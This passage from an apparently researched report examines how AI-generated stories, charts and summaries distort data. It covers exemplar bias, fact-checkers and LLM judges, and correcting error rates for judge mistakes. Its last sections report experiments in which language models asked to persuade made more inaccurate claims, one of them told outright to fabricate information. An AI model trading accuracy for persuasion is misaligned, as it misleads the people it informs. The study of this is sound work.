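This version still opens with the loss, and the thief makes it dramatic enough without the ovens. Business owners can't learn from it how likely they are to become victims, because the reports cover only businesses that were defrauded. If the association has 200,000 members, 1,000 reports a year is one for every 200 members, and about one member in 29,000 reports a loss of $25,000 or more each year. The true rates could be higher, since some victims never report the fraud.

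### How vivid cases change estimates

Communication researchers call a case that stands for a larger problem an exemplar, and its influence on readers exemplification. In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior* (2020), the psychologist Dolf Zillmann, who developed much of the theory, proposes that dangerous incidents seize people's attention and enter memory with little or no thought, and that those that also arouse strong emotion enter long-term emotional memory and influence later judgments of risk.

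*Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) describes an experiment that used a magazine report about carjacking. The researchers wrote versions whose example cases ranged from nearly representative to extremely distorted, and gave either precise or imprecise figures for how often victims were hurt. Some readers answered questions immediately and others after a delay.

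Readers of the most distorted version considered carjacking a more serious national problem than other readers did. Neither precise figures nor the delay reduced this effect. Those who read about victims being killed also greatly overestimated how often that happens. Yet readers rated all versions about equally accurate, so asking them whether a story seems fair is a poor way to detect a misleading choice of cases.

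Cornelia Betsch and colleagues found a similar result with vaccines. According to *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy*, participants first saw how often a fictitious vaccine caused adverse events, then read ten personal stories from an online forum. The more of those stories described an adverse event, the less participants intended to get vaccinated, although they had all seen the statistics. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, a systematic review, reports that in Betsch's research the number of adverse stories explained about 12% of the variation in perceived risk (η² = 0.12), in a sample of only about 60 people.

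Readers may also forget a correct rate sooner than the story beside it. In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) asked 984 people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. Participants received a statistic summarizing many reviews for one product and a story for another, which was a single review with details about the reviewer's experience. The table shows how far the statistic and the story each moved their guesses from the starting point of 50%.

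| Information | Immediately | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | About 20 points | About 5 points |
| Story | About 18 points | About 12 points |

The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that statistics lost 73% of their influence over the day, while stories lost 32%. Participants saw the story and the statistic for different products, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one text contains both. Still, someone who reads the rewritten bakery story today may remember the $25,000 next week and forget the seven in 1,000. If readers will act on the story much later, a typical case is safer, because they are likely to remember the case.

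### Why other experiments find no effect

Many studies find that stories have little or no special influence on people. *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* tested a news story about parents whose child had suffered a side effect from the measles vaccine. On its own, the story had no significant effect on any outcome except views on policy. Statistics from an expert did make people's responses more favorable to vaccination.

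*Facts Tell, Stories Sell?* compared narrative texts with expository ones that described identical symptoms and side effects. The narrative form did not make the information come to mind more easily or make the risk seem higher. Earlier research often compared a story with statistics that also differed in tone, order and illustrations, so it could not isolate the effect of narrative. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* reports that some reviews found narratives more persuasive than statistics, while a meta-analysis claimed the opposite. The failure to isolate narrative's effect may be one reason for this disagreement.

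These results come from comparing a story with an equivalent plain text, which tests the effect of form. The carjacking experiment kept the form the same and changed which victims appeared, so the findings don't conflict. A plain sentence about the bakery's $25,000 could therefore mislead as much as a dramatic scene about it. Across the wider research, exemplars seem to affect estimates of how common something is more than they affect personal opinions, though the average effect is modest and not very robust.

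A story's medium and emotional tone may also change its effect. *Vaccine communication*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which health stories had a significant effect as audio or video but not in print. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, describes an experiment in which highly emotional stories raised perceived risk more than other stories, but richly detailed ones did not. If that result holds more widely, emotional words such as "ruined" and "exhausted" distort readers' sense of risk more than details such as warm ovens.

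Adding a statistic to a frightening story may not calm readers. *Vaccine communication* also describes an experiment on the virus HPV in which a message that combined a story and statistics made people feel more at risk than either did alone. This is not necessarily an error, since people may have underestimated the danger before.

### Systems that start with a thesis

Some AI systems now choose the story as well as write it. *DataSTORM* produces reports from large databases, such as a record of 1.6 million violent conflicts and protests. It first collects findings from the web and the database. A language model then proposes up to three theses of at most ten words each. Its instructions require each thesis to take a position someone could disagree with and to contain no numbers. The system then searches further to build, test or refine the chosen thesis.

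The outline for the report starts with an "opening hook", followed by a mechanism, "human stakes" and implications. A model that follows it has to supply a cause and a human consequence, even if they aren't in the database.

A thesis could lead the system to collect only evidence that fits. The researchers therefore had a language model classify 342 pieces of evidence that entered the reports after the first thesis:

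| Relation to the first thesis | Pieces of evidence |
|---|---|
| Supports it | 267 (78%) |
| Qualifies it | 59 (17%) |
| Mixed | 13 (4%) |
| Refutes it | 3 (1%) |

In 40 revisions of its theses, the system made the thesis more specific 34 times and changed direction three times. The researchers take the 22% of evidence that was not purely supportive as a sign that revision reduces confirmation bias. That figure is weak support for the claim, because a well-chosen thesis and a biased search would both produce mostly supporting evidence. Telling the two apart would require searching the same database without a thesis and comparing the results.

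Before finishing a report, the system compares each cited passage with its source and rewrites unsupported claims. Five of 50 numerical claims still misstated their data, as an earlier section described. The check also can't detect an unrepresentative case. A sentence about the bakery would pass because the source supports it. The researchers acknowledge that the system inherits its language model's biases in selection and framing.

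The thesis does improve the reports in other ways. Without it, their coverage of points made by human experts fell from 62% to 49%. Ten evaluators with journalism experience also preferred the system's reports to those of OpenAI Deep Research in 57.5% of comparisons. They rated seven qualities, including originality, conflict and human consequences, but not accuracy.

*DataMagic* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that makes narrated videos with animated charts. One model plans several analyses of a table and gives each a priority. Other models extract the data and design a chart for each analysis. A "director" then selects charts based on how valuable their insights are and how well they cover the user's question. By default, it arranges them as a drama that builds to the most important finding.

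Each highlighted bar or point is linked to a row of data, so a viewer can trace it. The instructions also require numbers to match the data exactly, but they don't require the most striking finding to be representative. The researchers' example of good narration reaches its climax with sales in Asia growing by 58%. It gives total revenue for all regions but not for Asia, so viewers can't tell how much money the 58% represents.

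Xie and colleagues scored the videos on insight, narrative, animation, appearance and how well they met the request. They didn't score faithfulness separately, and a video about weather data received 4.6 out of 5 even though the evaluation noted a small numerical discrepancy. In a weaker video, about cotton farming, the narrator said 40.6% while the chart showed 40.9%. That difference is harmless, but it shows that linking a chart to its data doesn't guarantee that the narration will match.

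### Counting invented scenes

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) gives the most direct count of invention in a story made from records. It examined an autobiography that a language model had written from a person's data, and compared 366 of its narratives, each about one day, with the documented record of that person's life. Of these, 96.7% failed, leaving about 12 whose scene the record confirmed.

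A scene that failed the audit could still be true. The verdicts included "weak" and "unverified", and the model may have guessed correctly about an event that nobody documented. The result comes from one project about one life, so it isn't a general rate of invention, but it shows how little of a convincing memoir the record may support. According to the audit, most earlier evaluations of such systems tested attitudes, survey answers and surface facts, so they would not have revealed an invented scene.

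No comparable count seems to exist for data videos, audio overviews (AI-made conversations about a document) or composite case studies. It also appears that no study reports how extreme a case AI systems choose when they turn a set of records into a story.

### Four tests for a story

Anyone who has the records can judge a story with four tests. The table applies them to both versions of the bakery story.

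| Test | Maria's story | Rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the chosen case | 99.3, not disclosed | 99.3, disclosed |
| Unsupported details that bear on the conclusion | 3 | 0 |
| Base rate | Missing | Present |
| Labels on fictional parts | None | None needed |

The percentile is the share of records with a smaller value of the key quantity. If the reports are in a table called `reports`, one line of Python calculates it:

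```
(reports["loss"] < 25000).mean() * 100
```

An evaluator could pass any case whose loss falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and pass a more extreme one only if the story makes clear how unusual it is. A case can have a typical loss but an unusual cause, so the evaluator should also count the reports that share each cause the story emphasizes.

A detail bears on the conclusion if changing it could alter the reader's view of how likely, costly or preventable the fraud is. By that standard, Maria's exhaustion, her failure to check and her lost second shop all count, but her name and the ovens don't. Two people should mark the details separately. In the memoir audit, raters agreed well on whether a scene passed but only fairly on the kind of failure, partly because the rules didn't define "setting". A yes-or-no question with a clear definition is therefore safer than a scale.

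The base rate should appear near the case and use the same denominator as the records. "Seven in 1,000 reports" meets this standard, but "thousands of dollars are lost every day" does not, because it leaves out how many businesses share the loss.

Labels need to identify what is fictional, as in "Maria is not the owner's real name." The label "based on real events" isn't useful because readers can't tell which events are real.

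The percentile test can also show whether a system tends to pick extreme cases. An evaluator could give it 20 different sets of records, ask for one story about each, and note the percentile of each case it picks. A system picking at random would take six or more of the 20 cases from the top tenth only about 1% of the time. The evaluator should use the same neutral request each time, because asking for a "shocking" story would make an extreme case a reasonable choice.

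### When a label is enough

Someone could defend Maria's story by arguing that illustrations need invented details, since reports are often too brief to provide a scene. Changing a name also protects the victim. Readers know the writer wasn't in the bakery, so they may not treat the detail about warm ovens as evidence.

Some research supports the claim that strict faithfulness makes stories dull. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026), language models explained stock forecasts using only the evidence they received. Another model scored two versions of the system 4.93 and 4.89 out of 5 for staying within that evidence, but only about 2 for combining it into a narrative. The researchers suggest that the restriction may have limited the storytelling, but both versions had it, so the scores don't establish that it was the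 cause.

Disclosing an invented detail is enough when the detail doesn't affect the conclusion. If the bakery owner's name was changed, for example, readers only need a note saying so. Disclosure also works for an openly hypothetical example, such as "imagine a bakery that loses $200", if the amount is typical of the records and the writer says where it comes from.

A correction works less well when the story itself is misleading. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had given each of four imaginary companies a positive evaluation. With no information, the best estimate was 50%. For each company, participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a one-paragraph story that praised or criticized the company. They then learned that two of the recommendations, one with a story and one without,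 were about other companies, so their estimates for the two original companies should have returned to 50%.

After a bare recommendation, their estimates were still 1.3 percentage points away from 50% in the direction of the recommendation, compared with 4.2 points after a recommendation with a story. In another experiment, 1,000 people learned whether the information was relevant before they saw it, as they would with a label at the top of a story. An irrelevant story still moved estimates 3.1 points more than an irrelevant recommendation did.

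The effect is small, and the companies were imaginary. The stories were also irrelevant rather than fictional, so a label such as "invented example" might work better or worse. But after the irrelevant stories, people made less accurate estimates and were more confident in them. About a third of the effect came from participants who said the story had not influenced them. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the praise and criticism with neutral descriptions, the extra effect disappeared. Removing the emotional judgments from an invented scene may therefore help more than adding a disclaimer.

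Composite cases need care because they can be rarer than any real case in the records. Suppose 0.7% of the businesses lost at least $25,000, 2% closed afterwards, and 30% had a bank that refused to help. If these were independent, a story combining all three would describe about one report in 24,000, although each part came from a real one. Large losses probably make closure more likely, so the true figure could be higher. The writer can check by counting the reports with all three. If there are none, labeling the story "a composite of real cases" is accurate but doesn't tell readers that no business in the records had that experience.

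## How to check the checker

A person can compare one chart with its record in a few minutes, but a test of 1,000 renderings needs software to do most of the checking. Software makes mistakes too, so the distortion rate it reports depends partly on its own errors. Two numbers measure a checker's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of distorted renderings it flags, and specificity, the share of faithful renderings it passes.

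### Six methods applied to one trial

The table applies the main methods to the stroke trial, in which 20 of 10,000 people had a stroke on the placebo and 10 of 10,000 did on the drug.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A program looks for each number in the record | "0.3% on the placebo" | "0.2% on the drug", because 0.2% is in the other row |
| A model judges whether the record entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the record is | "0.2% on the drug" | "The drug halves the risk", which is true but lacks the denominator |
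| A model answers the same questions from the record and from the rendering | A missing denominator, if a question asks for it | Anything that no question covers |
| A model or person reads the values back out of the chart | A bar of the wrong height | A cut axis, because the bars still give 0.2% and 0.1% when read against it |
| A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the picture with the record | A hidden bar or an overstated title | Small errors of size |
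| People compare the rendering with the record | Any of these, and an unfair choice of data or cases | Errors they overlook, especially in long documents |

The third method depends on where the questions come from. The best-known programs of this kind take them from the rendering, as in "By how much did the drug reduce the risk?", so no question covers what the rendering leaves out. Questions taken from the form for the key quantity work better. The record contains the answer to "How many people in 1,000 had a stroke on the placebo?", but a summary without the denominator doesn't.

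### How well text checkers do

SummaC, from 2022, compared each sentence of a summary with each sentence of its source to test whether the source entailed the summary. QAFactEval, from the same period, generated questions from the summary and answered them from the source. MiniCheck, from 2024, is a small language model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, even when the claim combines facts from several sentences.

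The usual test for such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 sets of documents and claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing gets 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when most claims are supported. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a set of 558 news summaries, 89.8% of them faithful, so a checker that passed every summary would have an ordinary accuracy of 89.8%.

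*HalluGuard* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averages 77.4% across the 11 sets, with results ranging from 59.2% to 88.0%. A checker's average is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a new kind of document. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a newer checker that matches the best published ones on this benchmark, and warns that two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors.

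Suppose one checker has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and another has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Both average 77.5%. Given 1,000 claims of which 100 are wrong, the first flags 95 wrong claims and 360 correct ones, while the second flags 60 wrong claims and 45 correct ones. The first may be worth the extra work if a person will review every flag, but without that review, its 360 false alarms would make up most of the reported errors.

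Wording alone can also change a checker's score. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or using a logically equivalent negative. The scores from every automatic measure it tested changed to some degree. A difference in scores between two systems could therefore come from their style instead of their faithfulness.

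### Agreement on averages and on single items

*IGenBench* uses one judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score infographics. To choose it, *IGenBench* compared 12 models with three computer science undergraduates who answered the same yes-or-no questions about the pictures. Only Gemini passed the threshold of 0.8, with a correlation of 0.90 with the students. GLM-4.5V reached 0.75, GPT-5 mini reached 0.70, and some open models fell below 0.5.

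The correlation of 0.90 compares pass rates across samples of questions, so it doesn't mean that Gemini and the students agreed on 90% of the questions. The researchers drew 100 samples of 25 questions, calculated each sample's pass rate according to Gemini and according to the students, and correlated the two sets of rates. Within a sample, a wrong pass and a wrong fail cancel out. The ten image generators' pass rates also ranged from 10% to 90%, and even a poor judge can tell such samples apart.

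A judge can make many mistakes and still score well on this test. If it got one question in five wrong at random, and the samples came equally from the ten generators, its calculated correlation would be about 0.89 on averages of 25, but only about 0.6 on single questions.

The appendix has better evidence. Gemini disagreed with the students on 12.12% of the questions about whether sizes matched the data, mostly because it passed shapes of the wrong size. It disagreed on 2.5% of the questions about titles and about missing data, and on none about order. The samples may have been small, since 4 questions in 33 would give 12.12% and 1 in 40 would give 2.5%. If the figure for sizes comes from 4 in 33, the true rate could be from about 5% to 27%.

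Changing the judge hardly affected the generators' ranking, but it changed their scores. On 30 of the infographic requests, the generator Nano Banana passed 42% of checks with Gemini as the judge, 53% with GPT-5 mini and 63% with GLM-4.5V. A judge of this quality can be used to tell which of two very different systems is better, but not to establish how often either one fails.

### Why direct comparison beat verification code

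*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to check a written description of a chart when only the picture is available. In two of them, a multimodal model looks at the chart and judges the description directly. In the other two, a model first reads a data table off the picture, and a language model then writes code to test the description against that table. One version of each approach uses the original description, and the other uses a list of separate facts extracted from it.

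The researchers tested the methods on 938 points in 16 descriptions, which two of them had labeled by hand. Comparing the original description directly with the picture worked best. It found 88% of the errors, and about 94% of its flags were right, as implied by its F1 score of 0.91, which combines those two measures. Using code to check extracted facts found only 73% of the errors.

Each extra step gave the system another chance to lose information:

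- The model could misread the chart, after which even perfect code tested the description against the wrong table.
- The code could run without testing the right thing. To confirm that points formed a cluster in one region, a program might check only that at least one point was there. Faulty logic of this kind accounted for 20.3% of all the errors that the four methods made.
- The list of facts could drop a word that mattered. "Significantly increase" became "increases", so a description that exaggerated a small rise could pass.

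This result suggests caution about reading values back out of a chart, but it doesn't apply to someone who has the source record, because code can read the exact values from that record. When Wang and colleagues had seven models describe charts, the models often misread the heights of bars and lines that had no printed values, and mixed up which color stood for which category.

The 938 points also come from only 16 descriptions, so they are weaker evidence than 938 independent points would be. In a separate test on 80 descriptions, the automatic faithfulness scores correlated at 0.81 with experts' ratings. The correlation between pairs of experts was 0.86, but it was measured on only 12 descriptions.

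### Charts that mislead the checker

A cut or inverted axis can mislead a model as well as a human reader. For *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) made 800 pairs of charts. Each pair showed the same data in a sound chart and in one with one of eight misleading designs. Ten vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, answered the same multiple-choice question about both charts in a pair. For instance, they rated how strongly a line was rising or falling on a seven-point scale.

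Inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretched or squashed line charts did so for nine, and cut axes did for seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models, InternLM-7B and MiniCPM-V2.6, each gave significantly different answers for only three of the eight designs, while the other seven models each did so for six. All ten models are now outdated, and a significant change isn't necessarily a large one. Still, a judge that receives only the picture may make the same mistake as the reader. Giving it the source data and axis settings too would let it compare the impression the chart gives with the numbers.

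When asked whether a chart misleads, newer models tend to be too suspicious instead. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 of the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues had collected and labeled. Half of the posts were misleading. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.04 and 0.23. Gemma 3 called 99.7% of the posts misleading.

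GPT-5.4 did best. It recognized 86% of the misleading posts, but only 56% of the posts it flagged were misleading, which implies that it also flagged about two-thirds of the sound ones. About 24% of the posts in the original collection were misleading, and at that rate only about 29% of GPT-5.4's flags would be right.

The test may be harsher than ordinary use. The instructions mentioned that the chart might contain distortions, which could have made the models more likely to report them. Many of the posts also misled through their reasoning rather than through how the chart was drawn, and reasonable people could disagree about some of those labels.

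Blasilli and Angelini also tried 130 charts from a gallery of deceptive visualizations, and GPT-5.4 recognized at least 92% of them as misleading. But the gallery contained no sound charts, so Gemma 3 scored 99% by again flagging nearly everything. A test of a detector needs sound charts as well as misleading ones.

### Finding errors in financial documents

False alarms were also the main problem when models checked company accounts. For *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took the financial statements of 43 large American companies and changed one figure at a time, mostly by 0.5% to 20%. The main comparison used 62 altered statements and the 43 originals. In nine of 14 complete model runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the originals as inconsistent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 43. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms, but with only 43 originals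 tested, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

The models' arithmetic was usually right. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that the statement listed total current assets as $35.0 billion. The statement was simplified and left out other current assets. The instructions probably made this mistake more likely, because they listed subtotals for the models to check without saying that some items might be missing.

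A program that used fixed rules had the opposite weakness when it tested only 15 accounting relationships. It raised no false alarms but found only 53% of the errors in the full set. With twice as many rules, it found every error but also flagged every original. Some of the added rules, like GPT-4.1, treated the visible items as complete.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer texts, with 4,123 errors planted in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 48%, compared with 64% for people. The table shows how GPT-4o and people differed on reasoning errors, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table in the same document.

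| | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 28% |
| People | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had used it to write the planted errors, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, the results suggest having a model flag possible errors and a person confirm them, though He and colleagues did not test that combination. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because people working alone missed more than half of these errors. F1 scores dropped from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words, so a checker should get the relevant passage whenever someone can identify it.

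### Correcting a rate for the checker's errors

If a checker's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple arithmetic can correct the distortion rate it reports. The checker flags some distorted renderings and, by mistake, some faithful ones:

share flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

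true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 15% of 1,000 renderings as distorted, the estimated true rate is (0.15 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%, less than half the reported rate. At that rate, the judge would correctly flag about 57 of 71 distorted renderings and wrongly flag about 93 of 929 faithful ones, so most of its 150 flags would be false alarms.

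Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges, along with a margin of error that reflects uncertainty about the judge. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *r*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1),

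where *p* is the share flagged among *n* renderings, *r* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. People have labeled *m*₀ faithful and *m*₁ distorted renderings to measure the judge.

With 100 labeled renderings of each kind, the 95% interval around the 7% runs from 0 to about 16%. A person who checked 200 randomly chosen renderings without the judge and found 7% distorted would get a narrower interval, about 4% to 11%. Most of the judge's uncertainty comes from the specificity, because even a small error in the false-alarm rate matters when most renderings are faithful. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the same 200 labels would narrow the interval to 4.5% to 9.8%, and the judge would be worth using.

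The correction can produce an impossible rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 should flag about 10% of faithful renderings by mistake, so if it flagged only 8% of the renderings, the formula would give a rate of −3%. A weak judge also makes the divisor small, which magnifies every error in the estimate.

Comparing two systems is riskier still, because a judge may be less accurate on one system's output than on the other's. Suppose system A distorts 10% of its renderings and system B 5%, but the judge's specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B, perhaps because B writes in a more elaborate style. The judge flags 17% of A's renderings and 23% of B's. If we correct both figures using the judge's error rates on A, we get 10% for A and about 19% for B, so B wrongly appears to distort almost twice as many of its renderings as A.

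*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, using the same judge error rates for two models made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate. For one judge, the divisor in the formula was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Anyone who compares two systems should therefore label some output from each and measure the judge's error rates separately for each system.

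### Planting errors and changing the source

Sensitivity is hard to measure from ordinary output if distortions are rare. At a true rate of 7%, a person would have to inspect about 1,400 renderings to find 100 distorted ones. It is quicker to plant the errors:

1. Collect renderings that two people have confirmed as faithful.
2. Copy them and put one error in each copy, covering every type that matters: a wrong number, a swapped group, a missing denominator, a cut axis. Vary the size of the errors.
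3. Leave some renderings unchanged, and reword others without changing their meaning.
4. Run the checker on the whole collection in random order, and calculate its sensitivity for each type of error and its specificity on the rest.

Planting errors of increasing severity tests whether a checker distinguishes serious mistakes from small ones. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) does this by seeing whether the checker's scores rank the errors correctly. It also describes a 2024 study of 2,400 altered answers, in which language models acting as judges missed the loss of quality in more than half of cases on average. They did better when they had a reference answer, which for a rendering would be the completed form.

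A planted error has to look natural. Panda originally left the altered figures unrounded, so $532 million became $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited the odd decimals as the reason for its verdict. After rounding, it found 79% of the errors instead of 100%. The checker also has to be able to see the altered figure. In 119 of the 1,942 altered statements in the full set, the altered figure was in a line that the statement didn't show, and Panda excluded those statements from the scores.

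An evaluator can test the system that makes the renderings by changing a number in the source instead of in a rendering. Suppose the evaluator changes the number of strokes among people taking the drug from 10 to 14, updates every percentage that depends on it, and requests a new summary. A faithful summary should give a risk of 0.14% and a reduction of 30%. If the new summary still says that the drug halves the risk, the system isn't using the record for that claim and may be relying on something it learned in training. The evaluator should request several summaries of each version of the record.

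The same change can test the checker. A summary that was faithful to the old record contradicts the new one, so the checker's verdict should switch from pass to fail. *NumPert* (2025) applies this to fact-checking by changing numbers and testing whether language models' verdicts change accordingly. For a chart, one bar should change height in proportion and the others should stay the same.

### Testing what readers take away

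None of these checks measures what a reader concludes. *IGenBench* leaves that to user studies, and the direct way to measure it is to ask people for the number. To test the stroke summary, an evaluator could show the trial's results table to a randomly chosen half of the participants and the summary to the other half. Everyone would then answer the same open question: "If 1,000 people aged 60 to 75 took this drug for five years, how many strokes would it prevent?" The evaluator would compare the two groups' answers with each other and with the correct answer, which is one.

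The invented results below show why the whole distribution matters.

| Answer | Saw the table | Saw "The drug halves the risk of stroke" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 78% | 6% |
| 3 to 50 | 12% | 30% |
| More than 50 | 4% | 49% |
| "I don't know" | 6% | 15% |

A few answers of 500 would skew an average, which would also leave out people who realized they couldn't tell. The evaluator should instead set a tolerance beforehand and report the shares of answers within it, too high, too low and missing. The group that sees the record is essential, because people may misunderstand a table too. If only 40% answered correctly from the table and 80% from a chart, the chart would be an improvement on its source.

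Parts of this design already exist. In the mushroom experiment by Farmer and colleagues, readers of two versions of a story stated the risks they had understood from it. Mahbub and colleagues adapted their paired questions from a survey of human readers. But no published study appears to have compared what people understand from AI renderings with what they understand from the source records.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. A test with about 80 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 80% to 60%. At two minutes per person, testing one rendering takes a little over five hours of participants' time across both groups. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with the same probability requires about 290 people per group.

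That is too much for each of 1,000 renderings, and it would be wasteful to use the test to find a wrong number that a program can find. The test is worthwhile when many people will see one rendering or use it for a serious decision, as with a leaflet about a drug. It also suits a template that a system will fill in thousands of times, since testing the template once can prevent the same misunderstanding in every copy. And it is the best way to answer questions that the other methods can't, such as whether a cut axis, a dramatic title or a single unusual case changes the number that readers remember.

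## Whether a request to persuade adds distortion

People often ask AI for a summary that convinces, a chart with impact or a story that holds attention. If the result distorts the key quantity, the request may be the cause, but the system might have distorted it anyway. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the distortion rate under a neutral request and how much a request to persuade adds to it.

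The two numbers have different remedies. Suppose one system distorts 25% of its renderings under a neutral request and 27% under a persuasive one, while another distorts 2% and 20%. The first needs a better model or better checks, because rewording the request would barely help. Users of the second can avoid most of the distortion by asking neutrally.

No published study appears to report both rates for the same records. The largest body of evidence on persuasion and accuracy comes from politics.

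### The political persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The researchers measured how persuasive a model was by the difference between the groups' final ratings.

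Each model received one of eight requests at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others included a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting a lot of facts and evidence. The request for facts moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest request.

The researchers then checked what the models had told people. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. In the most persuasive models, however, the request for facts lowered that share considerably:

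| Model | Accurate claims, request for facts | Accurate claims, other requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o also made more claims when asked for facts, with more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At the rates in the table, that is an increase from about two inaccurate claims per conversation to more than nine.

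*Science* published the study on December 4, 2025, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) announced in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The published version gives the same accuracy figures as the July preprint.

The fall in accuracy is large, but its exact size depends on the automatic fact-checker. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the program's. All 198 came from an older version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show whether the program was equally reliable on the two models in the table. The researchers also chose messages that ranged evenly from inaccurate to accurate, which makes a high correlation more likely. If the program tended to give low ratings to precise statistics that it couldn't find online, it would have lowered the scores of messages written under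 the request for facts more than the others. The scores themselves are less certain than the differences between them, since GPT-4.5 scored 12 to 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without changing the request. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of the conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

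Using a reward model to choose replies from two open Llama models raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model favored whatever had changed minds before and was not instructed to prefer inaccurate replies. The replies it chose contained more claims.

A second method trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but barely changed how persuasive they were. Training on persuasive text therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate.

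The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so persuasion and inaccuracy may have risen for unrelated reasons.

### Did the inaccurate claims persuade people?

Inaccurate claims could have caused the extra persuasion, or they could have been a by-product of making more claims. To find out, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary request for facts, but persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The p-value of 0.157 implies a 95% interval from about −1.7 to +0.3, so telling the model to fabricate increased persuasion little, if at all.

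This supports the by-product explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction to fabricate added only 2.5 points of inaccuracy, too little to show much about how well fabrication works. Comparing all the conditions in the three experiments gives better support. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

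Models can also persuade people of things that are true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade quiz takers to choose either the right or the wrong answer. They chose the answer Claude argued for in 89% of cases when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 85% and 35% for paid human persuaders. Quiz takers would have known some of the right answers anyway, so the gap between 89% and 46% exaggerates the advantage of arguing for the truth. But people did answer more accurately when Claude argued for the right answers than when they took the quiz alone.

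### The same request on newer models

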